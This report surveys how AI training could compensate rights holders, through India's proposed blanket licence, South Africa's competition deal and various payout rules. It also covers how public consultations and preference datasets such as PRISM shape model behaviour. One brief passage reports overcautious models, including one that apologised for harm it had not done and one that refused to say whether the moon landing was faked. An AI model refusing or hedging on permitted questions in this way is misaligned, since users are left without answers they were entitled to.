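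A new nonprofit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training (CRCAT), would collect the money. Only organisations could join, one for each class of work, such as music or literature. Developers would disclose what kinds of material they had used, and those disclosures would guide how the money is divided between classes, according to LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*. Each member would then pay the individual owners.

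A writer of Telugu short stories, for example, could claim a share without belonging to a copyright society by entering her stories, with identifying details, in the literary organisation's online database. That should be easier than meeting the registration conditions of the Anthropic settlement, but she would still have to know that the database existed.

If nobody had set up an organisation for her class of work, CRCAT would hold that class's share of the royalties for three years. According to BestMediaInfo's *Govt AI panel backs blanket copyright license and royalties for GenAI training*, the money would then go to a welfare fund for creators in that field, which could pay for community studios, subsidised equipment and training. She might benefit from the fund's services, but she would not receive a royalty.

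Even an established system has to identify works before it can pay for them. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which distributes American streaming royalties, received reports of about $77.1 million in royalties for one monthly payout. The MLC's *May 2026 Royalty Distribution Recap* (2026) explains that the collective's staff match recordings to a database of songs and pay members the royalties they can match. Streaming services log every play, but a language model does not record which stories shaped an answer.

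A payout rule could also favour owners who are already prominent. GKToday's *Govt Working Paper Proposes Royalty Model for AI Access to Online Content*, a summary for exam candidates, mentions web traffic and a publisher's reputation as possible measures. Both are easy to apply to news sites but would bring little money to a respected Santali magazine with 2,000 readers.

None of this is law. The committee had promised a second working paper by February 2026, but in October it had still not prepared one and had gone quiet, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

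A court case could also affect the plan. OpenAI is challenging part of a ruling in a suit by the Indian news agency ANI, arguing that Indian copyright law cannot cover training on servers abroad (Business Standard, *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad*, 2026). If OpenAI wins that point, a developer that trains in Texas may not need an Indian licence. Parliament could respond by charging companies for selling AI services in India, wherever they train. Such a charge would use India's leverage, which is its market, more directly than copyright does.

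### European and South African alternatives

A study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee also recommended a statutory licence. EU law currently lets developers mine online works for commercial purposes unless the owner has opted out. Owners who don't opt out get no money, and those who do are paid only if a developer then asks for a licence. A statutory licence would pay both groups, but owners could no longer refuse. But in January 2026 the committee's members rejected the idea of a global licence that would allow training in return for a flat-rate payment.

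South Africa used competition law instead. The Competition Commission spent two years examining how search engines, social media and AI affect the news, and published its final report in November 2025. Google agreed to a package worth 688 million rand (about $40 million) over five years for national, community and vernacular media. Vernacular outlets publish or broadcast in African languages such as isiZulu.

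This approach suits outlets that copyright schemes tend to miss. A community radio station in Limpopo may own few registered works and get no chatbot citations, but a fund can support it because it serves listeners whom bigger broadcasters neglect. A freelance writer is better off under India's plan, which would pay for works, while a small station is probably better off under South Africa's package, which supports institutions.

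The South African money still came out of a negotiation. In its provisional report, the commission had asked Google for 300 to 500 million rand a year, and the final package averages about 138 million. Unlike a royalty linked to revenue, the package also ends after five years.

### Dividing the pool

A scheme's payout rule decides who benefits from the money it collects. For example, a hypothetical $100 million pool might have 10,000 members, with 50 outlets receiving 80% of the citations. That is roughly as concentrated as the news citations from OpenAI's models in Yang's audit.

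If the scheme pays purely by use, the 50 outlets share $80 million and the other 9,950 share $20 million. If it splits half the pool equally, every member first gets $5,000, and the scheme divides the remaining $50 million by use.

| Payout rule | Each of the 50 top outlets | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| All by use | $1.6 million | about $2,010 |
| Half equally, half by use | about $805,000 | about $6,005 |

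The payout rule matters as much as the right to be paid. The second rule triples a small member's income without raising what the AI company pays. A campaign that doubled the pool but kept the first rule would help that member less, bringing their income to about $4,020.

The 50 top outlets might not accept the second rule. In a voluntary collective like the ILC they can leave, and each would if it could get more than $805,000 alone. Suppose they all leave and the AI company's fee falls in proportion to use, to $20 million. The remaining members are then back to about $2,010 each, whichever rule they choose. A compulsory scheme can redistribute more because nobody can take their content elsewhere.

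The Swiss society ProLitteris, which divides around 10 million francs by a points system, is planning a smaller change. Its new rules would shift some of the money from widely read short texts to longer texts with fewer readers. Publisher and author each receive half. The Swiss Federal Institute of Intellectual Property must approve the change, so the affected members don't have the final say.

Disputes over how to divide royalties can last for years. A US appeals court threw out a copyright board's division of royalties for 2014 to 2017 cable retransmissions of television, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations*. Long delays do the most harm to the members with the least cash.

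### Cost, refusal, capture and antitrust

Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented from the committee's plan and called compulsory royalties a barrier to innovation. Startups usually have revenue long before they have profits, so a royalty on revenue would increase their losses. Royalties for past training would be even harder to plan for.

On the other hand, the payment would start only at launch and would grow with the business. At the hypothetical rate of 1%, a startup with revenue of $1 million would owe $10,000 and could train on the same works as Google. That is much cheaper than matching the largest private deals, though more expensive than copying for free. Paperwork is the bigger worry for small firms, since disclosing training data takes staff time regardless of revenue. Exempting firms below a certain size would remove most of that work.

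The loss of the right to refuse is harder to make up for. In February 2024, India's commerce ministry held that developers needed permission for commercial uses beyond the law's fair-dealing exceptions, according to SpicyIP's *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* (2026). The new plan would replace that permission with a fee. This is a good exchange for a local paper that no AI company would ever approach, because its refusal was worth nothing. But a royalty can't replace the right to refuse for an owner like the BBC or Te Hiku, which may refuse for reasons other than price.

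The Indian licence would cover only works that a developer had accessed lawfully, so a community could keep recordings of its elders out of training by putting them behind a login. But if it put them on an open website for its own young people, it could not forbid training on them. Developers would lose very little from an exemption for Indigenous archives and other sensitive material. Without one, a mandatory licence would take away the control that community licences try to establish.

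Some lawyers object to compulsory licensing even where nobody wants to refuse a licence. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) warns that fixed terms may hold back technology and the market for licences. It points to a voluntary alternative from the Copyright Clearance Center, an American licensing body, whose annual licences have let companies use millions of works in their internal AI systems since 2024. This works well for corporate customers, who already buy such licences, but it doesn't help much with the developers of general chatbots, who have mostly trained their models before negotiating.

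Large members can also capture a collective. They supply the most-used content and can threaten to leave, so their views on the payout rule will count for more. The ILC developed its rules with its publishers, perhaps with little input from authors. *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) covers research showing that licence fees go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher or record label. The Amsterdam paper considers levies on AI companies, as well as residual rights that authors would keep even after signing their copyright away. An even split like the Swiss one is a simpler protection. Outside approval of payout rules also helps if small members can afford to take part in the hearings.

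Competition law also limits collective licensing, since rivals who agree on a joint price may be running a cartel. American music licensing offers a precedent. Techdirt's *DOJ Makes Smart Decision On Music Licensing* (2016) traces the government's settlement with the industry back to 1941. The settlement lets ASCAP license its members' songs together, but ASCAP has to license anyone who applies, and a federal court sets the fee if the two sides can't agree.

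Those conditions protect radio stations and bars from a monopoly, but they also remove the threat that the 100 hypothetical newspapers relied on. A collective that has to license every applicant can't raise the price by withdrawing its members' content, so it depends on the judge. The ILC lets members sell separately, which probably lowers its antitrust risk but also lets an AI company buy from the most valuable members and ignore the others. A compulsory licence avoids the cartel problem because the state sets the price. Small publishers then need influence over the officials who choose the rate, and large technology companies will be lobbying them too.

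### Royalties and influence

These schemes are best at getting people paid. They can pay thousands of people whom no AI company would contact individually, and a mandatory licence can do so even if the developer would prefer not to pay. But each payment may be very small. If a million creators registered for the hypothetical $100 million pool, an equal share would be $100.

They can also improve presence. The Yahoo licence covers Scout's answers, so it could bring a small member's reporting to users through retrieval. India's plan would let developers train on works they might otherwise avoid for legal reasons. But neither arrangement obliges a developer to include anything. A company could pay its royalty and still leave out Santali text because cleaning it would take too much work.

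Receiving a royalty doesn't give rights holders influence over the preferences a model learns. A developer that pays 1% of its revenue in royalties can keep using the same example answers and raters. A payout rule based on citations even reverses the relationship, since how often the model already cites an outlet determines how much that outlet is paid.

Members may get a say over money, such as the payout rule or which licences they join. In India, individual creators would have that say only through the organisation for their class of work, and a government committee would set the rate. None of these bodies would decide how a chatbot should answer a question about caste or immigration. A Telugu writer with strong views on that would have to raise them with the developer, like any other member of the public.

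## Public consultations on how models should behave

Two developers have asked members of the public directly how a model should behave. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot. In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge its models' answers.

### How 1,002 Americans wrote a constitution

Anthropic's staff had compiled the constitution, or list of principles, used to train Claude. The company admitted that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing the model's values. Anthropic worked on an alternative with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation that had begun running what it called Alignment Assemblies earlier that year, according to the project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

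*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the two organisations used a survey company to recruit a sample of 1,002 adults that matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organisations relied on the company's demographic data, so they couldn't also balance the sample by race.

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the same experiment, adds that participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people were confused and wrote off-topic statements. The filter probably skewed the sample towards people interested in AI. Huang and colleagues assumed that it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but far more people have heard of ChatGPT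 than have discussed it with friends or family.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. Together they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The paper gives an average of 34, which seems to be votes per statement. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution.

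The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed on with Anthropic, leaving 275. It removed duplicates, nonsense and hateful remarks, but also anything it considered irrelevant or technically infeasible, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. It would presumably also have removed a statement that Anthropic should pay for its training data.

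### From votes to principles

Polis sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The organisers then gave each statement a score called group-aware consensus:

score = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does.

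Suppose group A contains four fifths of the participants (an invented figure). A statement supported by 95% of group A and 60% of group B has 88% support overall, but multiplying the two groups' rates gives it a score of only 0.57. Another statement, supported by 86% of both groups, is slightly less popular overall but scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have entered the constitution. The rule protects a minority from being outvoted, but only if its members vote alike often enough for Polis to classify them as a group.

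The researchers set the cut-off by counting 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and taking the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did not base it on a theory of how much agreement a rule needs. They matched the number because they worried that a longer or differently written constitution might not work in training. For the same reason they merged similar statements, though Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would have reflected majority opinion better in some ways.

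Researchers also reworded each statement as an instruction, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half the ideas in the finished document overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Two statements failed because the groups did not agree on them, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare.

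### The model trained on the public's rules

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a smaller version of Claude, one with the public constitution and the other with the company's. Their training was otherwise the same.

That included the prompts, which Anthropic now thinks was probably a mistake. A model can't learn much from a principle about people with disabilities if few of the prompts are relevant to it. The first versions of both models were also far too apologetic. One responded to "hey" by apologising for its inappropriate and harmful previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness. That balance changed the models' behaviour a good deal, but nobody had voted on it.

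The two models did equally well at general knowledge and school mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test whose questions don't include enough information to answer them. The differences were largest for disability and physical appearance. Human ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. For harm, the paper reports a barely significant gap but labels the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it's unclear which model did better. Anthropic's blog post reports no significant difference.

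Although ordinary Americans had written the public model's rules, its answers matched every American political group slightly less well than the other model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points, on the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had adapted from Pew. The researchers attribute this to the public model declining to give an opinion more often, because participants had asked for an impartial assistant. If so, people may endorse how a chatbot behaves without wanting it to share their politics, and a test of shared opinions would not measure that endorsement.

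The public model was also more willing to answer when the evidence was clear. It explained why scientists consider the moon landing real when asked whether it was faked, while the other model refused to answer. But these are selected examples, and the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

Both models were for research. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (Peter and Devlin, 2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models.

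### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave. Pilot consultations with about 1,000 people informed some edits to it, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A larger consultation followed in August 2025.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about a third of the participants lived in the United States and others in countries including Mexico, South Africa, the Netherlands, India, Kenya and Japan. Everyone had to be able to read English, but they could explain their choices in their own language.

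OpenAI's participants each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had generated on contentious subjects, and explained their rankings. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could add their own, whereas Anthropic's participants wrote or voted on general rules.

To test whether these people agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This is weaker support for the Spec than the figure suggests, because the participants had not been asked to read it. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5 had learned from human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may reflect tastes that the model and the participants share. But OpenAI had chosen prompts likely to divide people, so agreement on everyday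 questions could well be higher.

The biggest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. To turn these into proposed changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model look for patterns, draft new wording and test whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. Separately, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which changes to adopt, and the company did not check the final wording with the participants.

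OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, reproduces one adopted change. The old Spec allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group. The new wording allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contained this wording by October, with a campaign speech for "Candidate X" as an example of an acceptable answer. The change clarified an existing permission, so it may have had little effect on what ChatGPT writes.

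OpenAI turned down the bigger requests. Many participants wanted more political content tailored to particular people, but the company thought the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale was too high. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said it agreed in principle but needed to do more research and product work first. The October version still restricted erotica.

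In *CoVal* (January 2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published around 15,000 of the participants' criteria for 986 prompts. They then used these criteria to score new answers and asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank the answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage to several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For this prompt, it includes a point about gender equality but nothing about Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the participants' dominant views, and few of the participants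 are likely to have lived in rural Senegal.

### Who wrote Claude's 2026 constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. It lists five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and acknowledges external reviewers without naming them. Anthropic says it sought advice from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology.

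Expert advice can improve a document like this, but it isn't public input. A theologian may point out an assumption that a thousand survey participants would share, but nobody chose the theologian to speak for them. Readers also can't tell which passages the reviewers influenced. Peter and Devlin wrote before the new constitution appeared, so their count doesn't show whether the one public principle remains in it.

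| | Who set the agenda | Who could take part | Did the result bind the company? | Did a deployed model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, though participants could add statements | 1,002 US adults familiar with generative AI | No | One principle reached later models, according to Peter and Devlin |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | No | OpenAI changed the Model Spec, but the effect on its models is unclear |
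| Claude's constitution, 2026 | Anthropic | Staff, Claude models and external reviewers | No | Yes, but the reviewers' contribution is not public |

### Who has a claim to be represented

Huang and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than for the one true moral theory. A fair process can produce such principles even when people disagree about morality. In the 2023 experiment, every participant could vote and propose statements on equal terms. But treating participants equally doesn't settle who should participate. That choice matters because, as Ali and colleagues found, models trained on different groups' ratings behave differently, though the differences are small.

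On the broadest view, a consultation should include everyone a model affects. In one example in the Model Spec, a user asks for a letter that plays on the insecurities of a neighbour, John, to turn him against the mayor, and ChatGPT should refuse. The rule exists largely for John's sake, but he may never have used a chatbot, so a consultation limited to users could include the person who wants the letter and leave him out. However, a popular model affects nearly everybody in some way, and the principle gives little guidance on how to weigh John's interest against that of someone who asks ChatGPT about her medication every day.

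Users have a more specific claim to be consulted because they live with a model's defaults and know where it fails them. They are also easy to reach. But a vote among users would give the most influence to places where chatbots already work well. A Hausa speaker who gave up on ChatGPT because its answers were poor would have no vote on how to improve it. Anthropic's screening questions and OpenAI's English requirement both skewed their samples in this direction.

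People whose writing trained the model can argue that it wouldn't exist without them. Huang and colleagues note that these people are included in the data but cannot meaningfully help decide how the system turns out. Their contribution is a strong argument for payment or a right to refuse, but a weaker one for authority over the model's behaviour. Writing thousands of forum posts about routers doesn't give someone a special claim to decide how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager. If votes were allotted by amount of text, China's state media would have far more of them than Chinese Wikipedia's contributors.

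Finally, a consultation can seek out the people with the most at stake. Huang and colleagues cite research showing that the people a system harms most are well placed to recognise the harm. A blind user, for example, knows better than most whether an image description is useful. A representative sample serves such people badly, because a group that makes up 1% of the population will have about ten members in a sample of 1,000. But somebody has to decide who has the most at stake, and if the developer decides, it may overlook groups it knows little about.

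The group consulted should probably depend on the rule. A random sample of the public could reasonably decide how neutral a chatbot should be about politics. For a rule on describing disabilities, disabled people should have more influence than their numbers would give them, at least over which options go to a vote. If a rule protects people like John from users, users shouldn't be the only ones voting on it. Matching groups to rules requires more than one panel, though not the participation of everyone on earth. It is also a reason not to use a global sample in which a third of the people live in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

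### Whether to ask for preferences at all

Some philosophers and computer scientists think preferences are the wrong thing for these exercises to collect. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors, argues that a preference is a poor record of a person's values because it leaves out the reasons behind it. A reward score also assumes that values can be compared on a single scale, and the paper argues that some may not be comparable in this way. It adds that a theory of how to satisfy preferences consistently does not establish which preferences are acceptable.

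In one of OpenAI's prompts, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Under most of the published criteria, the model should warn the manager about the law and challenge the stereotype. But if the participants had happened to share the manager's opinion, the same method would have recorded their view as the preferred behaviour, even though popularity doesn't make an answer better.

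Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that developers align a system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. We already judge people this way. For example, a careers adviser has duties to clients and to the applicants whom a client might treat unfairly, and those duties don't depend on what previous clients wanted.

The two consultations partly meet this criticism. Anthropic's participants proposed rules for how an assistant ought to act, which is close to writing standards for a role. OpenAI's participants gave reasons, which anyone can now read and dispute. Yet both exercises ended by counting or averaging individual judgements, and participants had little chance to change their minds after hearing from others. OpenAI lists this as a limitation. People judged erotica, for example, without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence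 on a chatbot.

Setting standards for a role still requires consultation, because Zhi-Xuan and co-authors want everyone with a relevant stake to negotiate and agree on those standards. The question of who takes part therefore remains, and a company with all the bargaining power can dominate a negotiation about standards as easily as one about a news archive.

### Consultation without power

Peter and Devlin object mainly to who controls the process. They place Anthropic's experiment at the consultative end of the range, where people provide input but cannot determine the final model. They cite other researchers' warnings that such exercises can lend a company "a degree of political legitimacy" while it keeps control, or can disguise cheap labour as inclusion.

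Peter and Devlin's best evidence is that Anthropic adopted a single principle from more than 38,000 votes, but this somewhat overstates the case. Although they call the overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's low, it was about half, so Anthropic already had many of the public's ideas and didn't need to add them. The ideas it didn't already have are a fairer test. A company could have good grounds to reject one of these, but participants would need to know what those grounds were. OpenAI did better here by publishing its reasons for declining the two most popular requests.

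Peter and Devlin would rather let communities align models themselves. They suggest starting from an open model and training a small number of extra parameters on a community's judgements, which costs far less than retraining the whole model. In one of their two invented examples, communities train the characters that represent them in a video game and license the result to the studio. If the studio writes an insulting storyline, a community can withdraw its licence, much as Te Hiku can refuse access to its recordings.

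The other example is a chatbot that advises voters. For this they favour a more centralised arrangement in which political parties, citizens and independent monitors take part, because a separate chatbot for every party could deepen polarisation. So they don't think ownership by each group is always best, since who should hold power depends on what the model is for.

This approach gives people real influence over a model, but few others may use that model. Peter (2025) accepts in *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* that pretraining has already shaped much of what a model says, and that reaching a large audience takes expensive infrastructure. Even if a community aligned a small model perfectly, its members might still use ChatGPT. For them, a modest influence on OpenAI's Model Spec might be worth more than full control of an alternative.

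### Why developers keep the final decision

OpenAI gives several reasons for not treating its survey as binding. Participants judged single conversations, whereas the company has to consider what happens when the same rule applies to millions of people. A tool that writes a different letter for every voter in a country could be dangerous, even if a letter tailored to one voter looks harmless. OpenAI also has to consider whether a model can reliably work out what a user intends, and whether a proposal fits the company's safety policy and planned product changes. It is less willing to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users and other companies cannot override.

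OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that nobody can keep all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head. Anyone at the company may propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of the text, and staff from teams including research, safety, policy and legal approve the final version. They consider public feedback, among other things, and OpenAI says it has led to many changes since 2024.

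Anthropic's reasons are more technical. Its team found constitutional training harder than expected and doubted it could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. Engineers can't use a public vote to determine how much weight to give harmlessness data, and as happened with the apologetic models, the wrong weight can make a model behave badly even when its constitution is good.

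The argument about scale is persuasive, especially for political targeting, because most of the people who would receive the letters had not been asked. But developers also have their own interests. One of the three goals in the Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's "license to operate", roughly its ability to stay in business. A public panel might give that goal less weight than OpenAI's lawyers do, and outsiders can't see how often it determines the outcome of an internal review.

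These reasons also support a veto more than control of every earlier stage. OpenAI could have let participants write some of the prompts and comment on the final wording while keeping a veto. It could also have promised in advance to adopt any change that passed an agreed threshold unless it published a specific safety reason for refusing. OpenAI could still have refused tailored political content under that rule, because it gave such a reason.

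## Preference datasets built to represent more people

In late 2023, before OpenAI ran a similar project, researchers led by a team at the University of Oxford paid 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk to AI models and rate the answers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes the result.

Each PRISM participant first filled in a survey about their background, their beliefs and how they wanted AI to behave. They then had about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to them, and two had to be about something that divides people in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Participants had no guidelines on what makes an answer good, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had worked from OpenAI's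 instructions.

Each of PRISM's 68,371 ratings has an anonymous number that links it to the participant's survey. Most earlier datasets don't show who made which choice. The link lets researchers check whether a different group of people would have picked a different model. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this may be chance, since rankings from samples of only 100 people varied a lot.

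Kirk and colleagues also drew groups of participants at random, let each group choose its favourite model for everyone, and measured how much other people liked that model. In the American sample, people were less satisfied on average when 100 men chose than when 100 representative participants did. When 100 white people chose, the population as a whole seemed to do fine, but non-white participants were worse off. No model could please a majority, since even the most popular one had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice out of four.

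PRISM's sample is uneven. All the participants spoke English and found the study through Prolific, a website for paid research. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) note in *PLURAL* that over 65% were white and more than 40% came from the United States and Britain. The Oxford team had recruited extra people in those two countries because they were the only ones where Prolific could match samples to the census.

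### What 15,000 people chose

Better recruitment may not be enough, because even a perfectly representative group can rate only the answers it sees. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, studied this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help with stage fright, and chose one of four short answers to each, all written by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's ordinary answer, and the researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one fell in between.

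For 70% of the prompts, those values came from two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs:

- Traditional versus secular-rational values. Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values give these less importance and put more weight on reason and individual autonomy.
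- Survival versus self-expression values. Survival values stress economic and physical security, and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values stress the environment, equality for women and minorities, and a voice in political and economic decisions.

The researchers counted each secular-rational choice as 1, each balanced choice as 0.5 and each traditional choice as 0, then averaged each person's scores. Someone who picked two traditional answers, one balanced and one secular-rational would score 0.375. They scored the second dimension the same way, with self-expression as 1.

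People's scores varied widely within every country but surprisingly little between countries, possibly because the prompts covered mild subjects like wedding toasts. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are based on questions about subjects like God and abortion, which probably divide countries more.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more secular-rational or more self-expressive than the balanced answer people had seen. In English, nearly all the models scored on the secular-rational and self-expression side. They leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly. In Hindi, some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

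According to the study, the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. To calculate this, the researchers found the lowest score any model received on each of the two dimensions and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. If those lowest scores were 0.6 and 0.7 (invented figures), a person with 0.8 and 0.9 would count as a match, but one with 0.5 and 0.9 would not.

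The 41% leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's ordinary answer, which Americans did 61% of the time and Indians 35%, so it doesn't mean that people would dislike most of what these models write. The researchers excluded these choices because the ordinary answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, and including it would have given that side two of the four options. But excluding them also discards evidence that many people were content with an ordinary answer.

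It also leaves few choices per person. An average American's two scores would rest on only five or six choices altogether, so someone with no consistent leaning could easily get an extreme score by chance. The models' scores are averages over many more prompts. Some of the contrast between varied people and uniform models therefore comes from the method.

### Answers that nobody offers

The study's main argument doesn't depend on the 41% figure. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one about how healing takes time. If a model offers a religious rater four secular replies, she might pick the warmest. The reward model then learns to favour warmth but nothing about faith. Her choice affects training, but only by favouring one secular reply over another.

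Developers usually produce the options by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that, averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four responses contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. A model that gave a traditional answer 4% of the time on every prompt would produce about the same result, since the chance of at least one in four tries is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%. More randomness didn't reliably help, and it changed the wording more than the values.

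The models could write the missing answers but rarely did by default. The researchers therefore asked each model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one answer of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values rose from 30% to 53%, although the researchers' instruction didn't include either term.

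Replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. Under the usual method, GPT-4o began all four with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. With the new instruction, one reply urged the user to try five minutes of work, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

This could also help explain why models trained on different groups' ratings, such as women's and men's, often differ so little. Recruiting a wider range of raters has limited effect if they all choose among nearly identical answers.

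### What the wider choice did to training

To test the effect on training, the researchers paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of answers: answers Llama 3.3 70B wrote in the usual way, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from Llama alone. GPT-4o then picked the answers that best expressed a particular value, and the researchers trained models on its choices.

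The table shows how often GPT-4o rated the trained model as expressing the value better than the original model. A result of 50% means training made no difference. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on example answers and then with DPO.

| Value taught | Usual answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Varied answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
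| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

One model told to vary its answers was more useful than 21 models answering independently. Zhang and colleagues tested four methods on two sizes of Llama, and the varied answers did better in 31 of the 32 combinations. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples instead of retraining it. They overstate a little when they say that standard methods can't learn these preferences from PRISM, since 62% is still a modest improvement over 50%.

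GPT-4o both chose the winning answers and graded the trained models. It agreed with the researchers' own labels on 86% of comparisons for the first dimension and 78% for the second. Using the same judge twice is reasonable because the experiment tests whether a set of answers lets a model learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. But the experiment doesn't show that a religious Brazilian would like the trained model's answers. The researchers don't recommend releasing a model trained to express only one of these values, which is sensible because survival values include distrust of outsiders.

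### The people in Community Alignment

Meta then used varied answers to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 raters, separate from YouGov's respondents, in the same five countries at $28 to $90 an hour. For the first prompt in a conversation, they chose among three varied answers and one ordinary one, and for later prompts, among four varied answers. Their instructions were to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

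Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers. The rater also explained the choice in 44% of the comparisons.

The raters still don't closely resemble their countries' populations. In India, 69% were men, 74% were under 35 and about 82% had finished a degree or other post-secondary course. Everyone needed some English because the instructions were in English and the company checked explanations written in English, so people who speak only Hindi couldn't take part, even though Hindi is one of the dataset's languages. Raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Meta also offers a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but it couldn't balance them by education.

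Agarwal and colleagues tested how well a model learns a country's values from the dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on the dataset's Indian and Brazilian ratings, then compared each model's answers with that country's profile in GLOBE, a survey of middle managers. The Indian model moved moderately closer to its country's profile, but the Brazilian model did not.

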